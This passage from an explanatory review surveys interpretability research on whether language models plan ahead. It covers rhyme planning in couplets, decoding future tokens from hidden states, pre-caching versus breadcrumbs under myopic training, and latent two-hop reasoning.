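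Maar and colleagues found backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The tests also differ in how much evidence they require. In the regeneration test, the first line is gone and the steering is off, so only the remaining words can lead the model back to the rhyme, and any rate above chance counts as success. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place while they compared the two contexts. The steering already produces the new rhyme fairly often, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Their result shows that the steered wording has at most a small effect, and they say that the larger models did lean slightly in the expected direction.

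The interventions may also err in opposite directions. An average difference between two sets of lines includes everything that distinguishes them, including their subject, so an intervention that uses it may overstate how much of the change is due to rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen selected their rhyme features with a rule they describe as precise but likely to miss many. Their intervention may therefore have left part of the original rhyme in place and understated how much a complete change of rhyme would alter the line.

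Both results fit a model that writes most of the line freely and turns towards the rhyme in the last few words. The two heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma2 9B also have most of their influence late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen found possible examples of such short plans in the 14B model. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", so the plan seems to have covered only a phrase, not the whole line. Steering with features like this in simple children's stories changed one sentence to "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of the steered texts contained the word, made sense and had adapted their wording to it.

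### The last word or the newline

The planning site in Haiku was the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes from the last word of the first line in all their models, usually in the lower layers, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70B parameters.

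Probes trained to predict the rhyme word from hidden states did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models and in all the Gemma-3 models. In ordinary text, probe accuracy fell with distance from the word being predicted. If probe results were enough to establish where a plan is held, all of these models would have a planning site at the newline.

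Activation patching gave very different results. The researchers took pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and copied the hidden state at one token from the second prompt into the first. A successful patch makes the second line rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". At the newline, patching a single layer had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The success rate peaked at 0.63 in layer 33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.78. The interval is wide because the test used only five pairs, with 20 samples each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90.

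Ma and Rui also patched all layers at once. These are their rates for two sizes in each family, as the percentage of second lines that took the new rhyme:

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75 | 2 |

Even with only five pairs, the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large to be sampling error. Steering the largest model in each family led to the same conclusion. In Gemma-3-27B, steering worked better than patching, with rates of 0.85 to 0.95 at the newline in layers 30 to 40.

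In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the newline begins to work. The model seems to copy the rhyme information from the last word to the newline at about that depth. To find the heads responsible, Ma and Rui ranked them by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. Patching the top three did almost nothing, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of samples. A stricter version, which isolated the information those heads carried from the last word to the newline, changed it in 57 per cent. That is about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state, although the true share is uncertain with so few pairs.

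These five heads carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. The two heads in Gemma2 9B, a different model, carry it from the end of the first line into the second, which may be the next step of a similar route.

Patching the newline shows that it can control the rhyme, but not whether the model normally relies on it. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline might have influence only when researchers insert something there. Maar and colleagues provide evidence on this by blocking attention in Gemma3 27B to the last word, to the newline, or to both. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. It still rhymed and planned well when only one was blocked, though its regeneration scores were highest when both were available. The newline therefore contains usable rhyme information in normal writing, but the model can still rhyme well without it.

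Gemma2 9B also has a feature that responds to words that rhyme with "night". Maar and colleagues found it active again at the newline after a first line ending in that rhyme, but not at the newline after the second line, where the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the newline, which fits the failure of newline steering in that model.

Jacopin, whose study of September 2026 is the newest of the five, reached the same result as Ma and Rui in smaller models. Most of his experiments injected features that promote a particular word, and these injections might have failed at the newline because he had chosen the wrong features. So his final test used no transcoder and instead replaced the newline's hidden state at every layer with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for another rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines,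 compared with 4 without patching. Any plan at the newline in these models must therefore have very little influence on the rhyme.

He also found that injecting his features at the last word of an earlier line had no effect, although Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in a Llama model of the same size by patching at that position. The injection probably failed because the last word's hidden state represents a sound to match, and a feature that promotes a word as output does not change that sound.

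Ma and Rui leave open why some models use the newline and others don't. Size alone doesn't explain it, because Gemma2 9B, which they did not test, uses the newline and Llama-3-70B doesn't. Tokenization is another possible cause, because Gemma treats a comma and a following newline as two tokens while Qwen and Llama merge them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models tokenize text the same way as the 27B model, and patching their newlines had no effect.

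### Improvising the carrot couplet

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the couplet about the carrot to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's line. The team then searched for features that met two criteria: the feature promotes a specific later token, and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one word in between and removes the later token from the output. No feature or group of features met both. Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step, so the team concluded that the model had improvised.

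These criteria are strict and can miss some kinds of plan. The circuit for "habit" also contained features for sounds such as "et", which the search could not count as a plan because they do not promote one particular token. A model that held a rhyme sound and used it to influence several words would therefore count as improvising here, though it could pass the regeneration test. The team also considered only plans that change the very next token. Even so, suppressing the "habit" features did not change the earlier words, whereas it had in Haiku. This is good evidence against a plan for that specific word.

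In programming tasks, the same model seemed to plan in some places and improvise in others, even from one token to the next. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python requires an extra instruction containing the number 1. Just before the model wrote the comma that precedes this instruction, a feature that promotes "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The comma makes sense only if something follows it, so this closely resembles the choice between "a" and "an".

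Another of their examples is less convincing. The program has to compute tetrahedral numbers, and the team traces the plan for a "2" in the formula to a feature in the first layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. A hidden state that early in the network and the text can hold very little about the formula. Suppressing the feature may have damaged the model's reading of the task, which would also change the program and remove the "2". The criteria rule out interventions that produce nonsense, but not ones that lead to a coherent answer to a slightly different problem.

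Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version. On tasks the tuned model could solve, the base model did consistently well when the solution involved improvisation and less well when it involved planning. It still showed signs of planning, so they infer that instruction tuning improves an ability the base model already has. Maar and colleagues likewise found more planning after instruction tuning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, base models did slightly better than instruction-tuned ones with "a" and "an" but much worse with "is" and "are".

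### Whether looking back is planning

Most of these models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line and keep attending to it as they write. A critic could reasonably call this memory rather than planning, because that word, "wing" for example, is still in the text and the model can attend to it when producing the rhyme.

This objection weakens the evidence from steering and patching at the last word, because changing the sound to be matched would change the rhyme even if the model were improvising. On their own, the high rates in the middle column of the table above are evidence that the models rhyme, not that they plan.

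But a model that looks back may also be planning, depending on when the sound starts to affect its choice of words. If the sound affects only the last word, the model is improvising. If the model writes "golden" because "light" will follow and complete the rhyme, it has a plan by then, even if it formed that plan only a moment earlier. The regeneration test suggests that all 23 models do this at least a little, but it doesn't show that they chose "light" before starting the line.

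A planning site at the newline is somewhat better evidence, because the newline is the same token whatever the rhyme, so any rhyme information there must come from the network's own processing. That information could still be just a copy of the last word's sound. Three of the five heads in Gemma-3-27B attend almost entirely to that word, and the patching results would look the same if the newline contained only "rhymes with fear" and no candidate for the next rhyme.

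To test whether the models plan a specific word, Maar and colleagues steered them at the newline towards either "night" or "light". The two words rhyme, so a change of sound could not explain the result. Steering changed how often a line ended in the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B, and both effects were weaker than for a whole rhyme family. Gemma3 27B therefore provides the strongest evidence among these open models of a plan for a particular word. However, the published test used only one first line, about a forest path, and the steering vector may have partly captured the difference in subject between lines about night and lines about light.

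## What it shows that future words can be read from hidden states

In several of the open models that complete couplets, a probe can predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the newline, but patching that state hardly changes the rhyme. Researchers were decoding future words from hidden states before they had good tests for planning, and they have since decoded larger features of the text, such as the length of an answer and the subject of the next paragraph. Some of them took these results as evidence of planning. To judge whether they are, we need to know why a network trained to predict the next token would hold information about later ones.

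### Tokens beyond the next one

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J-6B writes "New York City". The hidden state at "in" is used to predict "New", but it might also contain information about "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could recover such later tokens from a single hidden state.

Their simplest method was a linear model trained to predict GPT-J's later outputs from that one vector. They also transplanted the hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether this second run wrote "New York City". In the most successful version, they replaced the words of the unrelated prompt with ten vectors, which they call a learned prompt, and adjusted these until the second run matched the original as closely as possible.

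The learned prompt correctly predicted the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that guesses each token only from the one before it. The learned prompt did best at layer 14 of 28, where the linear models were right about 25 per cent of the time and the ordinary prompts about 20 per cent. Accuracy for the immediate next token was highest in the last layer, so information about later tokens seems to be easiest to recover before the layers devoted mainly to the next output.

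Accuracy on names was similar to the average or slightly lower, even though a long name such as "New York City" has few likely endings once the model has started it. Accuracy depended much more on GPT-J's confidence. The learned prompt was right 95 per cent of the time when the model was at least 90 per cent confident in its prediction, compared with 26 per cent when confidence was below 30 per cent.

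These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which favours predictable text. The transplanted run also received the tokens in between, so "New" was already in its input when it had to produce "York". The baseline is therefore a fair comparison for the token after next, but not for later tokens, where the run had two or three real tokens to work from. Ordinary prompts did no better than the baseline, so reading later tokens from the hidden state mostly required a decoder trained for the purpose. The result is good evidence that the hidden state contains information about later tokens, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-J uses that information.

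### Whole answers and paragraphs

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict properties of a whole answer from the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used small neural networks, called probes, on Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7B or 8B parameters. The probes were trained to predict how long an answer would be, how many steps a maths solution would take, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Two others were trained to predict whether the model would answer a difficult question correctly and whether it would judge a factual statement correctly.

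In the instruction-tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones, and the other predictions were better than chance. The probes also kept some of their accuracy on new datasets, for example when trained on one collection of maths problems and tested on another. They predicted the length of an answer better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

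Dong and colleagues count any such success as "response planning". This standard seems too weak, because the prompt already reveals a lot about the answer. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and a hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one. A probe would do fairly well even if the hidden state recorded only the kind of request. The same problem affects what they call answer confidence, which is really whether the answer is correct. A probe could predict that by recognising difficult questions, even if the model had not yet computed an answer.

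The team also applied their probes while the model was writing. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the answer and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model first forming an overview, then writing token by token, and finally returning to the plan. A simpler explanation for the drop is that they had trained the probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, and the network may store the same information differently in the middle of a sentence. The later rise is also easy to explain without a plan, because a nearly finished story usually gives more clues about which animal comes next.

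In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) decoded text instead of a single property. They took the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second paragraph in two ways. In the first, they transplanted the hidden states into an almost empty prompt and let the model continue. In the second, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that represents the meaning of a passage, and a separate network turned that vector into text.

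Each reconstruction was scored by its similarity to the real paragraph. Text the model wrote from the empty prompt scored 0.20, the transplant 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A model that saw only the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, and one that saw all the preceding text scored 0.82. The hidden states at the break therefore held roughly as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens do.

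Most of that information was about the subject. The linear map produced text on at least a related subject in 76 per cent of cases, but matched details along with some supporting facts in only 3 per cent. For the transplant, the figures were 43 and 15 per cent. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt, they again recovered the general subject fairly often, but little else.

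Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model has not yet written, and they acknowledge that a complex decoder might infer a plan that isn't there. The comparison with an empty prompt makes this problem worse, because the hidden states can draw on everything before the break, while the empty prompt contains nothing about the subject. The next paragraph of an article about bees will probably be about bees, so a network that had only kept track of the subject would easily beat the empty-prompt baseline.

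### Why decoding is not enough

In Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, and so on, a probe can predict "10" from any hidden state that contains "4", because "10" always comes three tokens after "4". The probe can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't plan ahead.

They also repeated one of Dong and colleagues' tests and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600 per model, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt. Random guessing would give an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of about 0.25. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first, consistent with the original result. Among the Qwen3 models,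 the probe scored close to 0.6 for the 8B and 32B versions and less than 0.5 for the others.

The researchers then took the last token of one prompt and replaced its hidden states at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these hidden states held the plan, the new animal should have appeared in the story. It appeared in less than 10 per cent of cases for every model they patched, and in more than 70 per cent the original animal remained. A probe could therefore predict the animal fairly well from hidden states that had little effect on it.

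This is strong evidence against a planning site at the last token of the prompt, but weaker evidence that the model had no plan. The patched model could still attend to the whole first sentence of its story and choose an animal to fit. Hanna and Ameisen accept that if several features together determine the animal, an intervention would have to change all of them. They also found that patching worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen3 models.

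Their other argument is about backward planning. One of the stories continues with "a small, curious fox" that "darted into the garage". The words before "fox" would suit a cat or a mouse just as well, though perhaps not every animal. Even if the model had chosen the fox early, that choice doesn't seem to have affected the words leading up to it.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

If a network doesn't use this information to plan, it must be there for some other reason. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. In the Madison Square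 Garden example, a representation of New York City at "in" helps the model write "New", and it is a breadcrumb if it also helps the model write "York" later.

Both explanations depend on how training works. For each token of a training text, the model receives a penalty, called the loss, which is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training software then computes the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the total loss. Since later positions attend to earlier ones, the loss at a later position also depends on what the network computed earlier. Suppose $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the network's weights $\theta$ as it uses them at position $i$. The gradient of the total loss $\ell$ is then

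$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train each position to predict its own next token. The terms with $j > i$ make pre-caching possible by training each position to help later ones.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks without the terms where $j > i$, which they call myopic training. Later positions in a myopic network can still attend to earlier ones, but training no longer optimizes the earlier positions' computations to help the later ones, so any helpful information there is a breadcrumb. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic network and a normal one, measures how much the normal network gains from pre-caching.

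They first tried an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position $n$, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is 0, the network repeats its current number. When the switch is 1, the network needs the sines of the ten previous numbers, which is a lot to compute at once. The computation is much easier if every position computes the sine of its own number in the first layer, even though its own output never requires that sine, and later positions add up the results in the second layer.

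The normally trained network seems to have learned this method. With $p = 0.3$, its loss was 0.003, while the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Even with $p = 0.01$, when about 90 per cent of the sines are never needed, the normal network did far better than the myopic one. A linear probe could also read each sine from the first layer. In this rare case, the probe's success shows that the network computed the sine, because a linear probe cannot work it out from the number itself.

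On ordinary text, the gap was much smaller. The team trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, the myopic version gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability on (geometric) average. A version with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic version kept about 94 per cent of the reduction in loss that the normal version got from context. In a model of this size, the features computed to predict the next token seem to be nearly enough for predicting later tokens too.

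The gap could be small even with a lot of pre-caching if helping later predictions made next-token predictions worse by about the same amount. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained another network only to predict the next token, using earlier hidden states from the trained GPT-2. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than GPT-2's. Preparing for later tokens therefore makes GPT-2's next-token predictions only slightly worse.

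In the Pythia family, which the team tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew steadily from the 70-million-parameter model upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But they started from normally trained models and continued with either normal or myopic training. The myopic models may have kept some pre-caching from before, which would make the measured gap too small, or they may not have had time to adapt to its loss, which would make the gap too large. The direction of the trend is plausible, but extrapolating it to models hundreds of times larger would be unwise.

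### Where the training signal comes from

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that it learned because it helps in one place will also run in places where it doesn't help. They call this circuit sharing. For the hidden state at any given position and layer, they split the gradient into

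$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part passes through that hidden state to the prediction of the next token, and the pre-cached part passes through it to predictions of later tokens. The shared part bypasses that hidden state.

To find out which part of the gradient produced a feature, one study trained a small network, located the feature with a probe, and retrained the network from the same starting point on the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run, the study measured how far each part of the gradient moved the network towards the finished feature.

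They tried this on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent the board, including squares that make no difference to the next legal moves. For those squares, the direct part had no clear influence, but the pre-cached and shared parts both contributed. This helps explain why a probe can find information that the next token doesn't need. If the information is there because of the shared part, the network may not need it from that position for later tokens either.

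Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Myopic models had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal ones. They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. Simple grammar did not seem to require it, because probes could read parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model. In the middle layers, however, pre-caching had more influence than the direct part on a feature that tracks how far through the story a token comes.

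The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in GPT-2, although these models are much smaller. This doesn't fit well with the idea that pre-caching simply grows with size. But the two teams used different texts, and Rofin and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps, so part of their gap may be due to the myopic models learning more slowly.

Even a large gap between normal and myopic networks need not mean that a model plans. In one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks, the network must identify the token that most often followed "A" earlier in the sequence. Each position needs to record whether the token before it was "A", so that later positions can find the tokens that followed "A". Myopic networks reached only 76 per cent accuracy, while normal ones were nearly perfect. The record is a clear case of pre-caching, but it concerns a past token, and no future token has been selected.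 Language models often need similar look-ups, for example to repeat a name correctly, and these could account for much of the drop in performance that myopic training causes.

The best evidence for breadcrumbs comes from Gemma 2 2B, which Rofin and colleagues studied without retraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network similar to a transcoder, to divide the hidden states after one layer into about 16,000 features. They switched off each feature at a position $i$ where it was active and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's predicted probabilities for the token at position $j$. From this they computed

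$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A feature with a high $Q$ mainly affects later tokens, which suggests pre-caching, and one with a low $Q$ mainly affects the next token. Features at both extremes were often about code or the formal structure of text.

Next, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the same hidden states, and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, how much the maps relied on a feature correlated negatively with its $Q$. The features that best revealed future tokens tended to be those that mainly affected the next one, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts. If pre-caching were behind this look-ahead, the maps should have relied most on features with a high $Q$.

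The measure of pre-caching is approximate because it describes the finished model, not its training. But the result agrees with the small gap in GPT-2, and together they make breadcrumbs the better explanation for most of what probes and lenses recover from ordinary text in small models.

### Why planned rhymes can survive this

Rofin and colleagues go further and claim that look-ahead in language models does not come from implicit planning. Their experiment can't support such a general claim. A correlation over thousands of features describes the typical feature, and a few that carry a planned rhyme would barely affect it. Myopia gaps have the same limitation, because they average over every token in a text, and very few of those tokens are rhymes. The linear maps also covered only the next few tokens, less than the usual distance from a newline to the rhyme.

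The choice of model also matters. Nainani and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B improvised the carrot couplet, so a study of Gemma 2 2B could easily find no planned rhymes because the model hadn't planned any. They did find signs of planning when that model wrote code, which fits the extreme values of $Q$ for code-related features. The models in which the newline influences the rhyme are all larger, and those whose size is public have at least 9B parameters.

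Pre-caching also differs from planning. Whether a feature is a breadcrumb depends on why training produced it, while Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what the feature causes. The representation of the noun in the accountant sentence could be both a breadcrumb and a plan. It helps the model choose "an", the next token, so the direct part of the gradient could produce it, and a myopic network could in principle learn it.

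The "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better candidate for pre-caching because it is active at the newline, but its known effects come several words later. Nobody has trained a myopic version of Haiku, so pre-caching is only a guess about how the feature arose. The interventions that show what the feature does are valid whether or not that guess is right.

### How far ahead ordinary text can be decoded

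As a control for their study of couplets, Ma and Rui had the largest model they tested in each of three families continue ordinary passages, and trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens. When predicting eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequency.

In couplets, the rhyme word also comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, but the probes predicted it far better. This suggests that the models represent a word so far ahead only when the task calls for it. The comparison is not quite even, though, because a rhyme word has to match a sound the model has just read, which leaves the probe far fewer words to choose from than in ordinary text. The couplets also came from another language model and may have been unusually predictable.

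The control applies to exact words. The work on paragraphs shows that a subject can remain decodable for much longer, but models may not prepare a new subject very early. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They transplanted hidden states from around the break into an almost empty prompt and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. The similarity, averaged over 20 pairs, was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

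They take this as moderate evidence that the model works mainly on the current paragraph and starts on the next one only when it gets there. But the method may miss information about a later topic that is already in the hidden state. A hidden state from the middle of a paragraph about blockchain will make the run it is transplanted into write about blockchain, whatever else the state contains.

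## How models combine two facts without writing the middle step

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku answers in a single forward pass and never writes "Texas", so its output can't show whether the network took that middle step. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the answer depends on two facts. They use the term "bridge" for the unnamed entity that links the facts, which here is Texas.

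The network may also have memorised the answer. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so it could have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin", without using what it has learned about Texas.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this prompt contains both routes. On the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, and this group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The shortcut runs directly from the Dallas features to the ones that promote "Austin". The team concluded that the model does genuine two-step reasoning and also uses the shortcut.

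The researchers tested the longer route in Haiku itself by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those that promote capitals barely changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model wrote something that wasn't a capital. Haiku therefore seems to represent the state separately from the request for its capital, which would be surprising if it had only retrieved a memorised sentence.

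The changes in output are better evidence than the changes in other features. The team's intervention method guarantees that some effects between features will match the graph, so they regard the model's output as the most important check.

Their most convincing test replaced the bridge, Texas, with California. They gave Haiku the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and noted which features represented California when it answered "Sacramento". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku wrote "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and nothing in it suggested California. The network must have applied the request for a capital to whichever state the features represented. The team also tried bridges that were not US states, and some of these needed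 stronger activation before the answer changed.

The swap does not show how much Haiku normally relies on the longer route. A strong enough push towards California could override the shortcut even if the shortcut usually contributes more to "Austin". The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can combine the two facts, but weaker evidence that it needed to do so for such a familiar pair of cities. It also tests only one selected prompt and has the usual limits of an attribution graph.

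### When the first step finishes too late

Earlier studies looked for the same process in open models, over many more questions. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used 45,595 prompts of 52 types in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), and tested LLaMA-2 models with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the bridge is Stevie Wonder. To measure how strongly a model recalled him at layer $\ell$, they took the hidden state $x^\ell$ at the end of the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" and treated it as if it were the network's final state:

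$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell} = \log\, \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\, W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final state into a score for every token, so the result is the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". For the first hop, they checked whether this log probability was higher than it was for a similar prompt about "Thriller", which has a different singer. For the second hop, they intervened to raise the log probability and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

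The first hop worked as expected in about 70 per cent of cases and the second in about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Both hops worked together in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Results varied widely by prompt type, and for up to 23 per cent of types both hops worked in more than 80 per cent of cases. Larger models did better at the first hop but not at the second. These figures count any change in the right direction, however small, so they show that the two-step process exists but not that it determines the answer.

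In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where in the network each step takes place. Their questions included "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To screen out memorised answers, they also gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". They discarded the question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either one, because it could then reach the answer without the full description. This removed 10 to 14 per cent of 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

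The filter is useful but imperfect. If a training text contained the phrase "the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'", a model could have memorised the whole phrase and still failed on the shortened versions. The Dallas prompt might not have passed the filter, because "The capital of Dallas is" could easily lead a model to write "Austin".

The team transplanted hidden states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever entity they contain. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the team could first decode the bridge entity at layer 9 on average, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The final answer appeared at the last token of the prompt around layer 13 or 14. Between those layers, attention carried information from the first position to the second.

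This order creates a problem when the first step takes too long. A forward pass goes through each layer only once, and the network seems to store many facts in particular layers. If it identifies John Lennon at layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife at layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both underlying questions correctly. Using a method they called back-patching, they copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier layer at the same position, which gave the network a second chance to use the stored fact.

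| Model | Bridge first decoded, right answers (mean layer) | Bridge first decoded, wrong answers (mean layer) | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The last column covers patches at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. It counts a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes may be due to chance. The researchers say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to improve answers.

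The layer numbers support the explanation less consistently than the paper's title suggests. The bridge appeared in clearly later layers for wrong answers than for right ones in both Llama 3 models and Pythia 12B, but in slightly earlier layers in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Pythia 6.9B also had the most answers that back-patching could correct. Late resolution probably causes some failures, but back-patching may also help in other ways, such as strengthening a representation that was present early but too weak.

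### Teaching a model facts that it can't have memorised

A more reliable way to exclude memorised answers is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used 693 invented sets of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were fine-tuned on these facts, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included two-hop questions and their answers, to teach the models the skill. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts and then had to answer questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

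The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct answer about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models failed because the facts were stored in the wrong order across layers. If the network stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so wrong ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50 per cent, not at chance. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. The model still failed, as did models trained with an extra objective that rewarded them for representing the bridge at layer 10.

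The models did much better when only one fact was new. The team taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Then they asked about properties of those things that the model might already know, such as who created Scala. Across 17 small sets of facts, the model answered about 20 per cent of these questions without written reasoning. It knew roughly 65 per cent of the real facts, so it combined about a third of the pairs it could have.

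Although the score was only 20 per cent, the experiment provides the clearest evidence that a language model can combine facts it learned separately. No text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, because the researchers had invented her. Guessing a famous programmer can't explain the result either, because the model gave the correct answers considerably higher probability than answers shuffled between questions.

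Llama 3 8B also had some success with two invented facts when they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The training-document result is less informative because the model could have learned a direct association between Russ and Showing from seeing them together. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to read them there without having to retrieve either from its weights.

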